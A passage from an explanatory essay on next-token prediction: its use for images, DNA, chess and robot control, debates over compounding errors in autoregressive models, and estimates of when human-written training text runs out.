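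The transformer needed few changes. The best networks for images and mathematics were about ten times narrower, relative to their depth, than those for text. In the image and video models, some layers limited attention to nearby tokens and others to regularly spaced ones, following the rows of the picture. This saves compute but builds in an assumption about how images are structured.

Their advice on dividing compute between network size and data is less reliable. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use a network about five times larger and only twice the data. This is close to the advice for text that Hoffmann and colleagues later overturned.

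### Next-token prediction against diffusion

Most leading image generators of the early 2020s were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it from the whole picture at each step. In *Emu3*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to do without diffusion by training one transformer with 8 billion weights from scratch on text, images and video. The model follows the design of Llama 2, with a larger vocabulary that includes the 32,768 codes of its image tokenizer. A 512 × 512 image takes 4,096 tokens, far more than its caption, so the team gave image tokens half weight in the loss to stop them dominating training.

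People compared images made from 100 prompts, with three voters for each. Emu3 beat SDXL, a diffusion model, and did about as well as OpenAI's DALL-E 3. On automated tests, the best diffusion models still scored higher.

| Test | Emu3 | Best diffusion model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image contain what the prompt asks for? (GenEval, out of 1) | 0.66 | Stable Diffusion 3: 0.74 |
| The same, for long prompts (DPG-Bench, out of 100) | 80.6 | DALL-E 3: 83.5 |
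| Quality of generated video (VBench, out of 100) | 81.0 | Gen-3: 82.3 |

GPT-4V also helped Emu3's GenEval score by expanding the short prompts. Emu3's average video score combines mixed results. Its videos had the most movement of any model's but were the worst at showing the human action in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues claim that next-token prediction removes the need for diffusion, and their results support the claim that this is possible. But they also relied on other methods to get those results. They filtered the training images with a program that scores beauty, and they used about a million captions written by GPT-4V to train another model, which captioned the rest. Finally, they trained the image generator further on high-quality pictures and on human preferences.

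Pictures also have no natural order. Henighan and colleagues found that the loss on text and video falls steadily along the sequence, while on images it is highest for the first pixels and near the centre. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) therefore trains a model to predict a coarse version of the whole image, then a finer one, and so on. *Infinity* (2024) uses the same order with its own tokenizer and a separate text model to encode the prompt. Both models still predict each version from the earlier ones, but their designers built in more knowledge of images.

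Emu3's successor, *Emu3.5* (2025), was trained on over 10 trillion tokens of images, video and text, and then with reinforcement learning. It needs only 1,024 tokens for a 512 × 512 image, and its developers want to reduce that further. They also adapted it to produce tokens by a form of diffusion, which they report makes generation up to 20 times faster with no loss of quality. The two competing approaches are therefore partly being combined, with next-token prediction used for pretraining and diffusion for output.

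### Predicting DNA one letter at a time

DNA is an easier case because it is already a sequence, written in four letters. A predictor that guesses at random has a loss of 2 bits per letter. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model that was trained on 9 trillion letters from every major branch of life and can take in up to a million letters at once. NVIDIA, which helped develop the model, says that the larger version has 40 billion weights and that Evo 2 was trained on 30 times as much data as the first Evo model.

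Evo 2 can predict which mutations are harmful without being trained to do so. A researcher compares the probabilities the model gives a stretch of DNA with and without the mutation. If the mutation adds 6 bits to the loss, the changed sequence is 64 times less probable. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so they are rare in the genomes of living species, and a good predictor gives them a low probability. The method works on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and on mutations outside the genes that code for proteins. Like GPT-2's ability to summarize, this ability came from prediction alone, as premise 5 requires.

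The model's activations also contain features that match elements of protein structure and the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out, although none of these were labelled in the training data. Genomic models can also be prompted. In bacteria, genes with related functions often lie next to each other, so a gene's neighbours are evidence about what it does. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* used this by prompting the first Evo with the surroundings of known genes to generate new genes with similar functions.

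The evidence for the model's generated genomes is weaker. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* points out that researchers had judged them mostly by their statistical resemblance to real genomes, and that some tests might measure recall of related sequences in the training data. At that time, nobody had made one of these genomes in a laboratory and tested it in living cells. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year by its developers, describes a later design for a virus with 11 genes as a proof of concept.

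Some of what controls a genome is also hard to learn from the DNA sequence alone. Chromosomes fold into loops that bring distant stretches of DNA together. In *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model*, Lee (2026) made changes that should disrupt this folding, and the 7-billion-weight Evo 2 did not distinguish them from random changes. The model had learned the short patterns where a folding protein attaches, but not the larger arrangement. Lee recommends adding data on cell types and on which stretches touch, rather than longer contexts.

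Larger models do not always do better. *C3P* (2026) reports that PromoGen2, a model with 149 million weights, beat the first Evo, which has 7 billion, at predicting how active bacterial genes are from the DNA just before them. PromoGen2 was trained only on such regions, 59 million of them. Protein models have also plateaued at predicting the effects of mutations, with medium-sized versions matching or beating the largest. The best known, Meta's ESM series, fill in hidden parts of a protein instead of predicting the next part, so they are only indirect evidence about next-token prediction.

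Evo 2 applies next-token prediction to DNA, but modifies the transformer architecture used for text. It combines attention with convolution to handle very long sequences, as *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* explains.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues kept the transformer architecture but changed the objective, training models to judge chess moves without looking ahead. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion training examples, and the labeling would have taken a single computer process about 8,864 days.

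The network takes a position, written as 77 characters, followed by a move, and predicts which of 128 bins contains Stockfish's estimate of the move's value. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move and chooses the one with the best prediction. The table gives Elo ratings. A player rated 200 Elo above an opponent is expected to score about three-quarters of the available points.

| Player | Rating against programs on Lichess | Puzzles solved |
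|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | 2156 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | 2299 | 95.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1755 | 66.5% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 2713 | 99.8% |

Against people, the largest transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Its training data contained only 1.33% of the puzzle positions, so it could not have memorised most of the answers. However, when its five best moves all looked certain to win, the program played Stockfish's choice, because the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game.

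Ruoss and colleagues' result is good evidence that transformers can learn the results of a search when given enough data. It is weaker evidence for next-token prediction, because every example needed a label from Stockfish, which already played better than the trained network. Stockfish's judgement derives from human rules for evaluating positions, so the labels carried some of the knowledge that Sutton wanted to leave out. Small networks trained to predict Stockfish's chosen move, which is closer to next-token prediction, solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for those trained to predict the value of every move. Most of that gap arose because the values provide many more training examples.

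As with the tokens for planetary positions, an ordinary loss treats a prediction one bin away from the answer as no better than one fifty bins away. *Stop Regressing* (2024) spread each target over neighbouring bins, and the largest network then solved about as many puzzles as AlphaZero does with search. Ruoss and colleagues adopted this change.

Later chess transformers depart further from the way language models are built and trained. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the chess-specific design in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) beats their plain transformers of similar size with less compute. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a network from the same project, Leela Chess Zero. The network plays at grandmaster level without search, uses one token per square of the board, and learned from games against itself, as AlphaZero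 did.

### One network for 604 tasks

Gato, a DeepMind model, used a single set of weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) cites Sutton's essay as a reason to expect generic models to overtake specialised ones. Gato's transformer, with 1.2 billion weights, was small enough to control a robot in real time.

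Text uses the first 32,000 token numbers. For a robot's joints, a program divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and assigns them token numbers from 32,000 upwards. A torque of 0.3 falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665. Camera images are entered as patches, without a codebook. A recorded episode becomes one long sequence of alternating observations and actions.

Most of the control data came from programs that had each learned one task by reinforcement learning. Gato scored more than half as well as these programs on over 450 of its 604 tasks, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. But it beat the average person on only 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari data did so on 44. Gato's small network had to share its capacity among all the tasks, and Reed and colleagues expect a larger one to do better.

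Gato's loss counted only text and actions, so it learned what an expert would do next without learning to predict what the camera would show. Sutton sees the same gap in language models. Zhu describes newer systems, called world-action models, that learn both. An action for a robot arm may be only seven numbers, whereas a video frame can contain millions, so predicting the frame gives the network much more to learn from. These systems can also learn from video with no record of actions, as long as a smaller set of labelled examples links what happens on screen to motor commands. One such system chose actions about as well when it skipped predicting future frames during use, which suggests that predicting frames helps mainly during training.

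*RoboCat* (2023), another successor to Gato, applied the same method to 253 robot tasks. It learned new tasks from 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations each, then practised them to produce more training data.

### Could text replace the other data?

These systems show that prediction and transformers, separately or together, work on data that contain no language and usually improve with scale. This supports premise 1, although the developers chose which successes to publish. Each system learned from data in its own domain, so the results don't show that a model trained only on text would gain the same abilities.

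Reed and colleagues tested this on four tasks kept out of training, giving a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million weights, a limited number of demonstrations of each. Pretraining on text and images alone gave no benefit for balancing a pole and hurt learning on a robot assembly task. It helped with collecting apples in a simulated 3D world, possibly because the scenes looked like photographs. In Atari boxing, no kind of pretraining helped.

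That network was small. Later robot systems, such as Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), start from much larger models pretrained on images and text, but they still need robot demonstrations to learn which commands move the arm.

GPT-3.5 learned to play chess well above beginner level because people have posted many games on the web as lists of moves. Yet a transformer with only 9 million weights, trained on chess alone, was about 300 rating points stronger. People have written down far fewer joint torques than chess moves, so a model trained only on text has little data from which to learn to control movement.

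## Whether errors build up when a model writes one token at a time

When a language model writes one token at a time, an early error can make later errors more likely. Similarly, a robot arm that reaches slightly too far may end up in a position its demonstrations never covered, which makes its next movement more likely to go wrong. In pretraining, a language model always continues from the true text, a method called teacher forcing. If it predicts "entered" after "The ship" but the true next token is "left", it still continues from "left". When the model generates text, there is no true text to continue from, so if it picks "entered", every later token depends on that choice. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

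### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, concludes that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, he draws all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a small part of it. If every new token has a probability e of leaving the correct part, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

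P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per token (e) | Correct at 100 tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Length at which half of answers are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 tokens |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | About 69,000 tokens |

Halving e only doubles the length a model can manage, and LeCun calls the problem unfixable without a major redesign.

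The formula assumes that errors at different tokens are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that nothing the model writes later can repair them. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. His argument needs this assumption least, because if e is the chance of a mistake when everything so far is right, the probability of a correct answer is exactly the product of (1 − e) over all its tokens, even if later errors depend on earlier ones. The argument therefore depends on whether the error rate falls as a text gets longer and whether the model can correct its earlier errors.

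*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that most of the risk of error comes from a few key tokens, while grammar and context almost completely determine the others. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains ten key tokens, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and every other token has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The whole answer is correct 59% of the time. If every token had the same average error rate, the figure would be 60%, so uneven risk makes almost no difference by itself. But if an answer of 10,000 tokens contains only 20 key tokens, it is correct 32% of the time, compared with 0.6% at that constant rate. Accuracy falls more slowly with length than it would at a constant rate only if key tokens become rarer as texts get longer. This may happen in a story that settles its main choices early, but not in a long proof that keeps requiring new ones.

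The error rate can also rise as the text gets longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive prediction tasks and found that accuracy collapsed at lengths of roughly 10 to 300. Modern models can read far longer texts, so running out of context was not the main cause.

### Can a model recover from a mistake?

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether a mathematical model that allows recovery from errors would fit real systems better. If a correct text goes wrong with probability 1% at each step and a wrong one recovers with probability 10%, the probability that it is on the right track levels off at about 91% as the text gets longer. The forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* gives the example of models that write out their reasoning,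 reach a wrong intermediate answer and then correct it.

Whether that counts as recovery depends on the test. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures how far the output is from a reference text and assumes that adding tokens never reduces the distance. This suits a telephone number, in which every digit has to be right, but not a page of working that contains a false start and ends with the right result.

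Recovery is also harder for a network that has learned to predict text, because a mistake is evidence that the writer is careless, and a good predictor should then expect more mistakes. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models often got the last digit of a multiplication wrong when they generated the whole answer, although that digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. They did better when given the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that after a wrong digit, a model may continue the text as a wrong answer.

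*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula in which each earlier error makes later ones more likely. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and is multiplied by 1.01 at every step, it reaches 0.27% at step 100 and about 2% at step 300. The formula is only illustrative, since the paper does not fit it to any data.

### What imitation learning adds

Robotics researchers encountered this problem before language model researchers did. In imitation learning, a program copies an expert's recorded actions, as a self-driving car might copy a human driver. Next-token prediction is a special case in which the actions are tokens. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that a learner with an error rate of ε in the situations the expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it acts on its own for T steps.

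The expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the sequence length because one mistake can cause others. Suppose a learner has a 0.1% chance of leaving the expert's path at each step, and every step after it leaves is also a mistake. It makes about 5 mistakes on average over 100 steps and about 19 over 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes because the learner has twice as many chances to go wrong and, on average, twice as many steps remaining when it does.

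*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert shows what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains on those examples along with the earlier data. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to length, at least where a single wrong step is easy to recover from. For text, people would have to write correct continuations of the model's own flawed drafts, which would cost far more than collecting web pages.

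In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues at Google tried a less demanding method for recurrent networks, called scheduled sampling. During training, a program sometimes feeds the network its own previous token instead of the true one, and does so more often as training goes on. This improved results on image captioning and other tasks. But the targets still come from the true text, so the network can learn to write nonsense. If the true text is "in New York" and the network produces "Los" after "in", the next target is still "York", which trains the network to write "in Los York".

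Also in 2015, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues first trained a network to predict the next word, then gradually switched to reinforcement learning based on scores for whole sentences the network had written. Developers of current models do something similar on a much larger scale in post-training.

### When the growth vanishes

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the guaranteed bound on error need not depend on text length if the learner minimises the logarithmic loss, as language models do. The next-token losses in a text add up to the loss on the whole text, so training already fits the model to complete texts.

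Their proof then relies on a symmetry. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they have done exactly the same things. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert is acting, and a measurement on the expert's texts also holds for the learner's own. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, with probability at least 1 − δ,

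shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

The shortfall is how much worse the learner does than the expert on average. R is the highest possible score for a whole text, M is the number of networks the learner chooses among, and n is the number of texts from the expert. If R is 1, n is ten million, δ is 1%, and 10,000 bits are enough to specify any of the networks, the shortfall is at most 0.55 percentage points, whether the texts contain 100 tokens or 100,000. Human writers vary in what they write, and when the learner imitates them the shortfall shrinks more slowly with more data but still does not depend on the length of the texts.

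Besides a fixed maximum score, the result mainly requires that the network use the same weights at every step, as transformers do, and that one of the available networks match the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to imitate other networks. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitator noticeably worse. In a language-like task, closing brackets in the right order, it did worse on longer sequences, which they attribute to the more complex network those sequences require.

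In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that some available network matches the expert, an assumption that is unrealistic for all the text on the internet. They proved that next-token training can then pick a network much worse than the best one available, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. In the worst case, this is true of any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token. A different method avoids the growth in theory but is impractical to compute. The proofs use specially constructed cases, so they don't establish that errors build up this way in ordinary text. The results also suggest that scale might help, because a larger network can come closer to matching its corpus.

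### From one token to many

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, ask whether a low next-token loss also makes longer stretches of text realistic. They imagine a checker, a small network that reads the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, then has to tell whether those tokens come from the document or from the model. For example, a checker might look for brackets that never close.

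Any checker that flags the model's text more often than real text reveals an error in the model, and a developer could use it to make the flagged continuations less probable. Cao and Vempala prove that this would lower the loss per token by at least a²/(4k), where a is the difference between the two flagging rates and k is the length of the checked stretch in tokens. If a is 0.1 and k is 20, the loss falls by at least 0.000125 nats per token.

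Conversely, if training a slightly larger network lowers the loss by less than this amount, no checker below a certain size can have that advantage. The developer does not have to find a checker, because minimising the loss removes anything a small checker could have found. The required network size does not depend on the document's length.

The proof covers recurrent networks, not transformers, and assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each network size. The running time allowed for the network also grows exponentially with k. Every test starts from a real document, so the theorem covers the first k tokens a model writes after human text. It provides little evidence about much later tokens, although Cao and Vempala present it as an answer to accumulated error.

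They also give a case in which next-token prediction cannot succeed. The writer of "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model has to factor the product, which becomes infeasible for large enough numbers. Yudkowsky's list of hashes has the same asymmetry.

### A path that teacher forcing does not teach

Compounding errors would matter less if a program could check the model's work and go back, because a model that usually predicts the right next step could still be used to find a good plan. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) also argue that for some tasks, teacher forcing fails to produce an accurate next-token predictor.

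Their task is to find a route through a network. The prompt lists the links in random order, such as 7→4, 5→2, 2→9 and 5→7, and gives a start, 5, and a goal, 9. The answer is 5, 2, 9. Several separate paths leave the start, and only one reaches the goal. The route is easy to find by working backwards, because only one link leads to 9 and only one leads to 2.

In training, the network sees the correct answer up to each token it has to predict. Once it has "2", it can find "9" by looking up the link that begins with 2, without considering the goal. It soon learns this shortcut for every step except the choice of path at the start. From then on, it can learn to work backwards only from its errors on that one token, and a partly correct method doesn't reduce those errors. If there are ten candidate operations for each of five backward steps, the network has to find one combination among 100,000.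 *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that once the network has mastered the shortcut, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity, which is whether a list contains an odd or even number of 1s. Parity is hard to learn because a count that leaves out any item is no better than a guess.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 examples with numbers from 0 to 99. The networks fitted their training data perfectly, but on new examples they chose the right path about as often as chance, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. Given a randomly chosen first step, they followed that path to its end almost every time, which confirms that they had learned the shortcut. When the researchers reversed the answers so that the goal came first, even networks trained from scratch could solve the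 task. The architecture could therefore carry out the method, but the original order of the answer had prevented the networks from learning it.

Changing the objective helps in some cases. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the true answer tokens in the input with identical blanks, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. This worked on some of the easier graphs but failed on most. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), training on several future tokens at once beat next-token prediction on two paths of five nodes as the training set grew. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), the same approach failed on five paths of length five, and only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens scored perfectly.

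It is uncertain how much this matters for ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but have not tested, that models will write contrived stories. They reason that the resolution of a plot is easy to predict from the backstory, so training on it teaches little about planning the backstory. A model can also write out the backward search before it answers, which makes every step easy to predict. Their result does not conflict with findings that written reasoning makes such tasks learnable, because their training data contained no reasoning.

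### Rhymes chosen in advance

A model trained to predict the next token can still plan ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, and when they added a "green" feature, the line ended in "green".

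The interventions show that the planned word influenced the words leading up to it. Teacher forcing can produce this planning because attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the loss at a later position also trains the calculations at earlier ones. A rhyme prepared at the line break helps to predict the rest of the line. However, the evidence covers only plans for a single line, the method captures only part of what the network computes, and the model had also gone through post-training.

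### Measurements on long tasks

LeCun's slides cite *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, but only about 4% with four-digit numbers. After further training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on numbers of the lengths in its training data but failed on longer ones. This failure looks more like a method that did not generalise than like accumulated errors, so it only partly supports LeCun's formula.

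METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures how well models complete longer tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

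The formula could still hold despite these gains. If a model has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of work, the change from 3.5 to 214 minutes means that this chance fell from about 18% to 0.3%. In 2025 Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate of this kind explained METR's earlier results fairly well. The exponential shape may therefore be roughly right for a given model, but the claim that it dooms such models is much weaker because the failure rate has fallen so fast.

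METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. The horizon is measured in human time, not tokens. The models can also run programs and read error messages, so they can fix mistakes in ways that a model writing an answer in one go cannot.

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues worked directly on lowering the error rate in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs one at a time. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call chose a single move, given the current position and the strategy but not the earlier moves. Several calls voted on each move until one answer was far enough ahead, and the system finished without a mistake.

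Suppose each call is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and each move has only one possible wrong answer. With a single call per move, the model would almost certainly make a mistake within a thousand moves. If calls are repeated until one answer leads by four votes, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in 96 million, and the whole million-move puzzle succeeds about 99% of the time. The puzzle is a favourable case, because a few numbers describe its position completely and the researchers supplied the strategy. The result shows that software around a model can control accumulated errors when a task divides into small steps, but it does not show that the model can plan a million steps.

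### The share of post-training

Reinforcement learning in post-training directly addresses the mismatch between training and generation, because it trains a model on text that the model itself has written. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that applying reinforcement learning to one base model raised its average score on a mathematics competition for school students from 15.6% to 71.0%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, also wrote longer solutions and went back over its own steps more often.

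Results from OpenAI's models support the same conclusion. METR's horizon grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 while the loss of the base models hardly changed, which fits Mowshowitz's view that post-training and reasoning brought most of the progress in that period. Better software for connecting models to tools may also have contributed. No published experiment has measured exactly how much each contributed. Pretraining remains necessary in practice, because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that a model already sometimes produces.

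### What LeCun says now

LeCun repeated the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* (2025). That December, on *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he said that more synthetic data, post-training and adjustments to reinforcement learning would never lead to superintelligence.

His more recent case relies less on the formula. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he argues that nobody can predict every detail of the physical world, that a "pure" language model cannot plan by searching for actions that reach a goal, and that post-training cannot cover an endless range of unusual questions. He accepts that systems can reason by generating many candidates and having a second network choose among them, but he no longer counts these as pure language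 models.

Given this distinction, the Tower of Hanoi result does not refute his claim, because it depended on voting. His 2024 slides are harder to defend. In them he blamed the token-by-token process itself, and reasoning models still write every token that way, including in mathematics, which the slides listed among the things such models are not good for. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he now accepts that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but calls them "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as industrial video.

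His company, AMI Labs, is building systems that predict abstract summaries of what will happen after an action, instead of every pixel or word. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an early example from Meta, V-JEPA 2, controlled a robot that moved objects it had not seen before, but planning with such models is so far limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

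## What happens when human text runs out

Companies can keep building chips and power stations for a long time, but the supply of human-written text is limited. Scaling requires more text as well as more compute, because a given amount of compute lowers the loss most when the network and the text grow together.

### How much text a training run needs

Compute C is about 6 × N × D for N weights and D tokens, and DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per weight sets N to D/20, so

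C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

and D is the square root of C/0.3. A hundred times the compute therefore calls for ten times the text. The last column below compares the result with 300 trillion tokens, a common estimate of the usable human text on the public web.

| Compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.55 trillion | 11 trillion | 4% |
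| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 14% |
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 15 trillion | 300 trillion | 100% |
| 5 × 10²⁹ | 65 trillion | 1,290 trillion | 430% |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 37 tokens per weight, and developers often use many more to get a network that takes less compute to run. At 100 tokens per weight, a training run would use up the 300 trillion tokens at 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a fifth of the compute in the third row.

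### Estimating the stock

The 300 trillion figure comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token. These figures imply about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that varied each figure within its margin of error gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

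From experiments with filters, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use between 10% and 40% of this text for training, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. They multiplied this by 3 to 5 because a developer can train on the same text more than once. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, gives the result as 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure already includes repetition, so repeating the text can't increase it further.

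The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4 times a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined that trend with a forecast of compute and expected developers to use the whole stock of human text between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% range), with 2028 as the median. The date would move to 2027 if developers trained on five times the rule's number of tokens per weight, and to 2025 if they trained on a hundred times that number. Microsoft was still short of the limit with MAI-Base-1, whose 30 trillion training tokens are a tenth of the stock.

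In the first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, roughly half from the web and half from collections such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform such collections, which multiplied the estimate by five, and that models could usefully train on the same text more than once, which multiplied it by another two to five. Both increases came from better use of existing text. The size of the stock depends on what developers know how to use, which is a reason to distrust any exact date for running out.

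If the use of text grew 2.4 times a year, a stock ten times larger than estimated would last only about 2.6 years longer. Private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but using this text would seriously violate people's privacy, and competing companies control it. Paying people to write more would also be difficult. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

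Sutskever said in a talk in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data". He has since said, according to Transformer, that 2020 to 2025 was the age of scaling and that AI is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Epoch AI is more optimistic in *AI in 2030*. It expects the largest models of 2030 to use a thousand times the compute of the largest models when the report was written, which by the rule above would take about 32 times as much text. It says that finding the data may be hard, but expects synthetic data, along with images and video, to make the problem "surmountable".

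### Larger networks and repeated text

A developer who has run out of text can still enlarge the network. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, an infinitely large network trained on 300 trillion tokens would reach the same loss as a balanced run with about 80 times the compute of a balanced run on those tokens. Epoch AI's calculation gives a similar figure, about 100 times, after which the gains stop. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond DeepMind's experiments, which used hundreds of times less text.

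The other simple remedy is to train on the same text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) by fitting a formula for how much new text would have produced an equally good model. Villalobos and colleagues report that repetition could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text, so four passes over a quarter of the corpus worked as well as one pass over all of it. Each later pass helps less, and however many there are, the total gain is equivalent to at most 3 to 15 times the original amount of text. Reaching the upper end would waste a great deal of compute, so Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at 5 times.

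Training on a repeated token takes as much compute as training on a new one. After the first pass, the training loss stops measuring how well the network compresses new text, because part of any improvement may be memorisation. Developers then have to use text they kept out of training to tell whether the network is still finding regularities.

### Filtering and rewriting

Filtering shrinks the supply of text but makes what remains more useful. Max Marion and colleagues (2023) started with text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which ordinary filters had cut to a fifth of its size. The researchers then used a model's perplexity on each passage to discard half of what was left, and got the best results by training on the remaining tenth of the original text. Adding the discarded half back seemed no better than training on that tenth repeatedly.

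Villalobos and colleagues expected little from selection of this kind. In the studies they cite, it helped less than tripling the data in one case and about as much as adding 20% more data in another. Patel and Han later measured a 12-fold gain from better corpora. One reason for the difference is that Patel and Han compared whole corpora from 2019 to 2025, while Marion and colleagues measured the extra benefit of discarding some of the text that had already passed ordinary filters. If the easy filtering is now done, future gains may be closer to the smaller figures.

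Developers also use models to write new training text, or to rewrite web pages as textbook passages and question-and-answer pairs. According to a 2026 article in The Next Web about Sutton's criticism of synthetic data, Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on 50 types of synthetic data totaling about 400 billion tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic corpus of about 10 trillion tokens for pretraining its Nemotron models. Nvidia's corpus is about two-thirds the size of Llama 3.1 405B's training set.

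Rewriting can make more of the loss depend on the facts in a text, though it can't add a fact that neither the page nor the rewriting model contains. Suppose one token in twenty on a rambling web page depends on its main point, and rewriting raises this to one in five. The same compute then trains the network on four times as many of these tokens. The new network also learns the rewriting model's mistakes and habits of style. Nvidia and Microsoft's investment shows that developers think rewriting is worthwhile despite these flaws, but not how much ability it adds per token.

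### Model collapse

By 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, which is close to the number of good-quality words in Common Crawl. That is enough text to end the shortage in quantity, but quantity is not all that matters.

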